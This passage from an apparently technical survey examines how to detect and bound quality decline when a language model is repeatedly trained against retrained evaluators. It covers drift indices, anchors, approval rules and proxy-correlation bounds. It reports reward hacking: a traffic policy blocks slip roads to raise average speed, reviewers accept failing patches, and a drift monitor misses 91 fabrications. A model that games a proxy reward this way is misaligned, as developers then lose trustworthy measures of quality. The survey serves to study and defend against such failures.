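Several proposals try to give warning of a decline by measuring how far a system has changed. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, combine four kinds of change from the starting model's answers into a *Goal Drift Index*:

| Kind of change | What the index measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Distance between numerical representations of the answers' meaning | 0.38 |
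| Distributional | Shift in the range of recent answers | 0.29 |
| Structural | Length, number of lines, lists and code blocks | 0.21 |
| Lexical | Difference in word frequencies | 0.12 |

The process stops if the index exceeds a threshold, which was 0.44 in the experiments. Measuring change from the starting model is sensible because it detects a large total change even when each step is small. KL divergence from π_0 has the same advantage.

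But the evidence that the index detects a decline is thin. Sahoo and colleagues prompted an 8-billion-parameter model to revise its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles, without retraining the model or an evaluator. Average quality rose by 18.3% on programming, 16.8% on maths and 3.8% on truthfulness, so there was no overall decline to find. They expected more drift without monitoring but did not run that comparison. They also set the threshold using only 18 tasks. The paper gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another, which makes its results on stability hard to interpret.

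The clearest example comes from the truthfulness tasks, where the model broke the rules 170 times, including 91 fabrications, while the average index was 0.354, well below the threshold. Separate checks for specific violations found the problems, which is a good reason to test directly for known faults.

The index measures how much answers have changed, not whether they have improved or worsened. Changing one digit in a calculation can make an answer wrong while barely affecting any of the four components. Adding useful working can double an answer's length, which is enough to maximize the length part of the structural score. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index may miss problems that the starting model already had.

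Shan and Shao propose tracking the evaluator instead, by measuring the correlation between its current and original scores on a fixed set of answers. They suggest checking the scores against a fixed, capable judge or human annotations, and calling for an audit or a new rubric if the correlation falls too far.

Whether this would detect a shift depends on the answers in the set. In the agreeableness example, suppose that all the answers come from π_0 and that their accuracy has a standard deviation of 1, five times that of their agreeableness. If the two qualities are unrelated, the first and tenth evaluators' scores have a correlation of about 0.98, even though the evaluators rank π_0 and π_10 in opposite orders. If half the answers come from π_10, the correlation falls to about 0.89, which could still be mistaken for ordinary noise. Comparing the two policies' average scores under each evaluator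 shows the reversal directly.

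## What guarantee could hold across rounds?

The checks described so far find a decline after it has happened. A developer can also require each new policy or evaluator to meet a condition that covers more than the latest round. The table compares four ways to do this. As before, ε is the largest error an evaluator makes on the policies it compares. An *anchor* is a set of trusted labels or tasks that developers keep fixed across rounds and out of training.

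| Design | What it guarantees | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare every policy with π_0 and allow a total loss of B | The last policy is worse than π_0 by at most B + 2ε | The latest evaluator is accurate on both policies | The loop can lose gains it has made since π_0 |
| Require approval from every evaluator so far | A loss of at most 2ε, with ε taken from the most accurate evaluator | At least one evaluator is accurate | Old evaluators can block real improvements |
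| Calculate a lower bound on the true gain in each round | The bounds add up over the run | Trusted ratings of the current policy's answers reflect the true objective | New ratings every round, and very small steps |
| Let an anchor decide which evaluator to adopt | The evaluator's accuracy on the anchor falls by at most twice the measurement error at each replacement | The anchor is correct and covers what the policy produces | Building and renewing the anchor, with no guarantee for the policy |

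### Comparing every policy with the first

Drug trials have the same problem with chains of comparisons. When an effective drug already exists, researchers often run a *non-inferiority trial*, which tests whether a new drug is at most a set margin worse than the existing one. The new drug may be worth having because it is safer or cheaper. But if each accepted drug becomes the standard for the next trial, a series of small losses in effectiveness can end with a drug that is useless or harmful. Researchers call this *bio-creep*.

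Setting a non-inferiority margin for each trial doesn't prevent gradual decline. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, regulators typically aim to preserve at least half of the standard drug's effect. If the first drug saves 8 patients in every 100, its successor might save 4, the next 2 and the one after that 1.

Simulations differ on how likely this is. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) found that bio-creep was rare unless the standard drug's effect changed from one trial to the next. That exception matters for training loops because retraining the evaluator can change the old policy's score between rounds.

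*Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim and colleagues, 2020) considers four successive drugs that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard. If all patients take the drug they were assigned, the first drug has a 2% chance of being accepted. At that rate, all four would be accepted about once in six million attempts. If 30% of the patients in each group switch to the other group's drug, the fourth has a 7% chance of becoming the new standard, or roughly even odds in each trial. Switching hides a real difference by making the two groups' results more alike. An evaluator that can't tell similar policies apart has the same effect on any test that tolerates small losses.

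The remedy is to return to the original comparison. *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing margins at least partly on the trials that first compared the standard drug with a placebo. *Through the looking glass* reports that the European Medicines Agency suggests including a placebo group wherever possible, but notes that this is often unethical when an effective treatment exists. To find the shortest effective course of treatment, *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* proposes testing all the durations in one trial. Developers of language models can make the original comparison more easily, because they can run π_0 again without harming anyone.

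Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated rules for approving updates to a diagnostic model. They measured the model's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update had to improve at least one of these and lower neither by more than 5 percentage points.

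In one simulation, the proposed updates got steadily worse. Each was 2.5 points worse than the current model on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. In another, the proposals improved for fifteen steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the sensitivity of the final model.

| Rule | Steady decline | Rises and falls |
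|---|---|---|
| Keep the original model | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved model | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update only with the last approved model led to bio-creep in the first simulation. Comparing with the original model prevented this, but lost about 5 points of earlier gains in the second simulation because almost any update could beat the weak original. Comparing with every approved model worked well in both simulations.

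That rule was slower to approve good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the run was 75.3%, compared with 77.1% for the rule that used only the last approved model. It also has a limited allowance for mistakes, which each test draws on and which is restored after a set number of steps. Feng and colleagues note that the rule can't control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of performance.

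The rule did badly when the ranking of the models kept changing over time. Its sensitivity then averaged 68.7%, compared with 71.2% from keeping the original model. As *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out, such procedures control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Feng and colleagues measured every model against known diagnoses, so their results help with choosing a comparator but don't test a retrained evaluator.

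A training loop can use the same remedy by accepting π_k only if

S_k(π_k) ≥ S_k(π_0) − B,

where B is the total loss that the developer is willing to tolerate. If the evaluator's error is at most ε on both policies, then

J(π_k) ≥ J(π_0) − B − 2ε.

The number of rounds doesn't appear in the guarantee, because only the latest comparison contributes any evaluator error. Dividing B between the rounds and comparing each policy with its predecessor would give a much weaker guarantee, because the evaluators' errors could then add up as well.

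With B = 0, this rule rejects π_2 in the accumulated-error example, but it accepts every policy in the agreeableness example, where the round-k evaluator scores π_k above π_0 by 0.005k². Although the comparator is fixed, the evaluator changes each round, and its error on the newest policy becomes too large for the bound to be useful. Protecting against shared shift also requires a fixed judge, such as a panel of people who follow the same instructions every time.

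The developer can also compare each candidate with the best policy so far to avoid losing later gains. This second comparison can also reject a good update by mistake.

### Approval by every evaluator so far

A developer who has kept the old evaluators can require all of them, along with the current one, to approve each new policy. The developer then accepts π_k only if T_j(π_k) is zero or more for every j from 1 to k, where T_j(π) is, as before, the amount by which evaluator j scores policy π above π_0.

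As with a single fixed evaluator, if evaluator j's error never exceeds ε_j, its approval means the policy is worse than π_0 by at most 2ε_j. All of these limits hold at once, so the loss is at most twice the smallest ε_j, and the developer doesn't need to know which evaluator has it.

This rule stops the decline in both earlier examples. In the accumulated error example, the first evaluator rejects π_2. In the agreeableness example, the first evaluator rejects π_3, by which time accuracy has fallen by 0.03, compared with an eventual fall of 0.55 without the rule.

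Every evaluator needs to compare the new policy with π_0. If the rule only required every evaluator to score π_k at least as high as π_{k−1}, the fifth evaluator would take part from round 5 onwards and never score π_0. Only the first evaluator's comparisons would cover the whole run, so the guarantee would depend on that evaluator, whose training data are furthest from the final policy's answers.

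A new evaluator may also score the current policy below π_0, even though all the earlier evaluators approved of it. The developer then has to return to a policy that all the evaluators accept, including the new one. π_0 is always such a policy, because it scores zero under every evaluator.

Running the rule for ten rounds requires 65 average scores, compared with 20 for the ordinary per-round test. The extra computation is usually small compared with training. The bigger drawback is that the rule can block real improvements. If each evaluator has a 90% chance of approving a real improvement and their mistakes are independent, ten evaluators all approve it only 35% of the time.

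Old evaluators also make mistakes in a consistent direction. Suppose the first evaluator scores helpfulness plus 0.2 times length. A later policy is more helpful than π_0 by 0.1, but its answers are one unit shorter, so its score falls by 0.1. The first evaluator rejects it, and collecting more data won't change that. Developers retrain evaluators to correct such mistakes, but a rule that requires unanimous approval preserves them all.

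Training against the minimum score doesn't reliably avoid the problem. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, it gave little benefit with the smaller reward models.

A less strict rule could require approval from eight of ten evaluators. If at least three of the ten are accurate to within ε, at least one accurate evaluator must be among the eight, so the loss is still at most 2ε. Two outdated evaluators can then object without blocking a change, but the developer has to trust three evaluators instead of one. None of these rules helps with an error that all the evaluators share.

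### A lower bound on the true gain

In both designs so far, the guarantee depends on a limit on the evaluator's error. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead uses the correlation r between the evaluator's scores and the true reward, measured on the behaviour of a *base policy*. Developers can estimate this correlation more directly. In one example, a traffic simulation, average speed stands in for short journey times. The two are correlated when cars behave like human drivers. But a policy trained to raise average speed learned to block the slip roads onto a motorway, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while the waiting cars stood still.

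Their theorem gives a lower bound on the change in true reward. With π_{k−1} as the base policy and S_k as the evaluator, it becomes

[J(π_k) − J(π_{k−1})] / σ_J ≥ (1/r) · { [S_k(π_k) − S_k(π_{k−1})] / σ_S − √((1 − r²) · χ²) }.

Here σ_J and σ_S are the standard deviations of true quality and of the score over the old policy's answers. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is the average of π_k(y | x) / π_{k−1}(y | x) over the new policy's answers, minus 1. The theorem requires that r be positive and that the new policy never give an answer the old one would never give.

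The proof rescales true quality and the score so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 on the old policy's answers. It then subtracts r times the quality from the score, which leaves the part of the score that quality doesn't explain. This remainder has variance 1 − r², and moving to the new policy can raise its average by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Any further rise in the score must come from quality.

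Suppose r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.64, so the deduction is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If the average score rises by 0.8 standard deviations, true quality rises by at least (0.8 − 0.48) / 0.8 = 0.40 standard deviations. If the score rises by only 0.4, the lower bound is −0.10, so the theorem doesn't rule out a small loss.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for a single base policy, but the bounds add up if a developer applies the theorem again in every round. Let L_k be the right-hand side in round k and σ_k the standard deviation of true quality for that round's base policy. Then

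J(π_K) − J(π_0) ≥ σ_1L_1 + σ_2L_2 + … + σ_KL_K.

The intermediate policies cancel, as in the earlier sums. The evaluators can all be different and don't need a common zero point or unit, because the formula rescales each one. If no L_k is negative, the last policy is at least as good as the first.

The developer has to measure r again in each round because r describes the evaluator on one policy's answers, and training tends to lower it. Suppose quality and score are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, and training selects high-scoring answers until the spread of scores is halved. The correlation on the new answers falls to about 0.55, even if the evaluator stays the same. For a score gain of 0.6 with χ² = 0.64, using the old value of 0.8 would give a guaranteed true gain of 0.15, but the correct bound allows a loss of 0.12.

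Measuring the correlation requires trusted ratings of a sample of the current policy's answers. The sample need not be very large, since 400 ratings give a standard error of about 0.02 when the true correlation is 0.8. Random noise in the ratings lowers the measured correlation, which weakens the guarantee without making it false, but a bias that the raters share with the evaluator raises the correlation and can make the guarantee false. A reward model can add a different constant for each prompt, so the developer should subtract each prompt's average score and average rating before computing the correlation.

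The deduction grows very fast as the policy moves, because the chi-squared divergence is at least e^KL − 1, where KL is the KL divergence in nats. At r = 0.8, the theorem guarantees something only if the score gain is at least 0.79 standard deviations for a step of 1 nat, or at least 7.3 for a step of 5 nats. In the retraining simulations, policies moved by tens or hundreds of nats, which is much too far for this bound to be useful.

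Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that in some problems the bound never rises above zero, even though a better policy exists. A developer who insisted on a positive bound would make no progress on those problems.

Their experiments support the general approach more than the exact guarantee. In the language-model experiment, the starting policy scored 16.37 on a gold reward model. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence raised it to 16.94 and training with the usual KL penalty raised it to 16.81. However, both penalized results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer couldn't identify without measuring that reward. The experiment also had only one round.

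### An anchor that chooses the evaluator

The *Red Queen Gödel Machine*, the system by Iacob and colleagues that replaces its evaluators at set checkpoints, uses an anchor to control those replacements. It searches for better agents by editing their code and prompts while the underlying language model stays the same. Each version in its archive contains agents that do the work, such as a programmer or a writer of scientific papers, and evaluators that judge it. The period between checkpoints is an *epoch*, and the process works as follows:

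1. The system freezes one evaluator for the epoch and uses it to score all the agents.
2. At the checkpoint, it compares this evaluator with its challengers on the anchor. For paper reviewers the anchor consists of human accept-or-reject decisions, and for graders of olympiad proofs it consists of human marks.
3. A challenger takes over only if it has a higher score. Ties keep the old evaluator.
4. The system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator but keeps independent evidence, such as the results of running a program's tests.
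5. It scores old agents again with the new evaluator when the search returns to them.

The anchor score is a cautious estimate of accuracy that accounts for the amount of evidence, so nine correct judgements out of ten rank below 85 correct out of 100. Erasing old scores prevents the system from comparing one agent's score under an old evaluator with another agent's score under a new one. When Iacob and colleagues turned erasure off, outdated scores accumulated and the system stopped replacing its reviewers.

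Let Q(e) be evaluator e's exact accuracy on the anchor, and suppose each estimate is within η of it. The system picks the evaluator with the highest estimate, so

Q(e_new) ≥ Q(e_old) − 2η.

If η is 0.03, the system could replace an evaluator that has 80% accuracy with one that has 74%. If the system instead tests every candidate on the complete anchor, η is zero and each replacement must raise accuracy. An anchor of 100 equally weighted items then allows at most 100 replacements.

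A second version of the bound covers a standard that changes. After replacing a paper reviewer, the system collects the machine-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted, and gives later candidates credit for rejecting them. Half of a candidate's score comes from accepting good papers in the anchor, a quarter from rejecting bad ones and a quarter from rejecting papers in this extra pool. Because the pool changes, so does the function Q:

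Q_{j+1}(e_{j+1}) ≥ Q_j(e_j) − 2η_j − δ_j.

The drift term δ_j is the largest change that the new pool makes to any evaluator's score. It can't exceed 0.25, because the pool supplies only a quarter of the total, but a few drift terms of that size would make the bound useless over a run. Using the pool also assumes that the new reviewer should reject papers the old one accepted, although nobody has checked that those papers are bad.

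Both bounds limit how far the evaluator's accuracy on the anchor can fall, but neither includes a policy or the true objective J, so the agents could still get worse in ways that the anchor doesn't cover. Tests provide a separate anchor for the programmer's code, but the paper writer and the proof writer have no such anchor, so the system can only identify the best writers within each epoch. Iacob and colleagues had to use outside judges to compare writers from different epochs.

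The programming results slightly favour the system. On 28 held-out tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, the system's best programmer solved 23 (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for a search with a fixed evaluator. That difference could easily be chance. On another programming benchmark, with 166 tasks, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three tasks.

The code reviewers' record also makes it hard to credit them with the DeepSWE result. The system replaced its reviewer 11 times. The anchor score rose from 0.03 to 0.22 over the first three replacements, and the winning programmer appeared at that point. But every reviewer before the last accepted 82% to 100% of the patches that failed their tests, except possibly the initial reviewer, for which the paper gives no figures. The last reviewer, with an anchor score of 0.48, accepted 21% of failing patches but only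 35% of passing ones. The anchor scores had improved for most of the run while the reviewers provided almost no useful information about new patches.

The case for replacing evaluators is stronger in paper writing, where the fixed reviewer ended up accepting every validation paper. A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers by a writer from the new system and 21.8% of papers by one from the fixed-evaluator search, at similar cost. One of the four reviewers came from the new system, but without it the rates were 42% and 26%. No human experts judged the papers.

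On 100 held-out papers, the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search agreed with the human decisions 88% of the time, compared with 84% for the best reviewer from the new system and 80% for the one that system had trained to be stricter on machine-written papers. The stricter reviewer accepted machine-written and human-written papers at similar rates, while the fixed-evaluator reviewer was much more lenient towards machine-written ones. Equal rates are the right target only if the two kinds of paper are equally good.

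Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify by Doing*, adapted the Red Queen Gödel Machine to work without labelled anchors. The adapted version completed 33.7% of 600 office tasks, compared with 22.3% for a single attempt by the same model. Their own method also replaces evaluators without using labels, but adopts a new one only if a fixed reviewer prefers its findings to the current evaluator's on the same outputs, whichever findings are shown first. This method completed 37.0% of the tasks, compared with 35.4% when the evaluator stayed the same.

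Agents can therefore improve without an anchor, but outside information helped more than any of these refinements. A simpler search completed 31.8% of the tasks without benchmark scores and 42.6% with them. The second figure is partly an upper limit, because the search used the same scoring that determined its final result.

### How anchors fail

An anchor becomes less reliable each time a developer uses it to choose something. Suppose 20 candidate evaluators are each correct 80% of the time, make independent mistakes, and take the same 100-item test. The highest scorer will typically get about 87%, and the developer will adopt it expecting an improvement that doesn't exist. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping a second set of labels that they use only rarely. They can also collect new items by the same procedure each time. Feng and colleagues, for example, test updates only on newly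 collected data. A third option is to require stronger evidence when they reuse items, as TRUST does.

An anchor also covers only some of what a policy will produce. If an evaluator is right on 95% of the anchor and the anchor represents 80% of real use, the developer can be sure only that the evaluator is right at least 76% of the time overall. Coverage usually gets worse during a run because the policy changes while the anchor stays fixed. Adding recent answers improves coverage but changes the anchor, so the developer should report results for the original items separately. Otherwise, a change in the test could look like a change in the evaluator.

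Biased labels are harder to notice, because an evaluator that copies the bias scores better on the anchor. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the human decisions in their anchors are imperfect, and that a good anchor limits evaluators to its own standard. If reviewers tend to accept papers with impressive but irrelevant mathematics, evaluators that predict their decisions more accurately will reward such mathematics more consistently.

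Finally, the developer's aim may change for a good reason, as in the earlier example of a new tax rule. The developer then has to correct the anchor's labels, and guarantees from earlier rounds no longer hold because they refer to the old objective.

But a developer could explain away any shared shift by deciding that the aim had changed. To guard against this, someone outside the training loop should approve the new labels and record the reason before seeing which policy scores better on them. The developer should also keep the old anchor and score both policies on it. Comparing the improvement on the old anchor with the improvement on the new labels shows how much of the apparent progress comes from the new labels.
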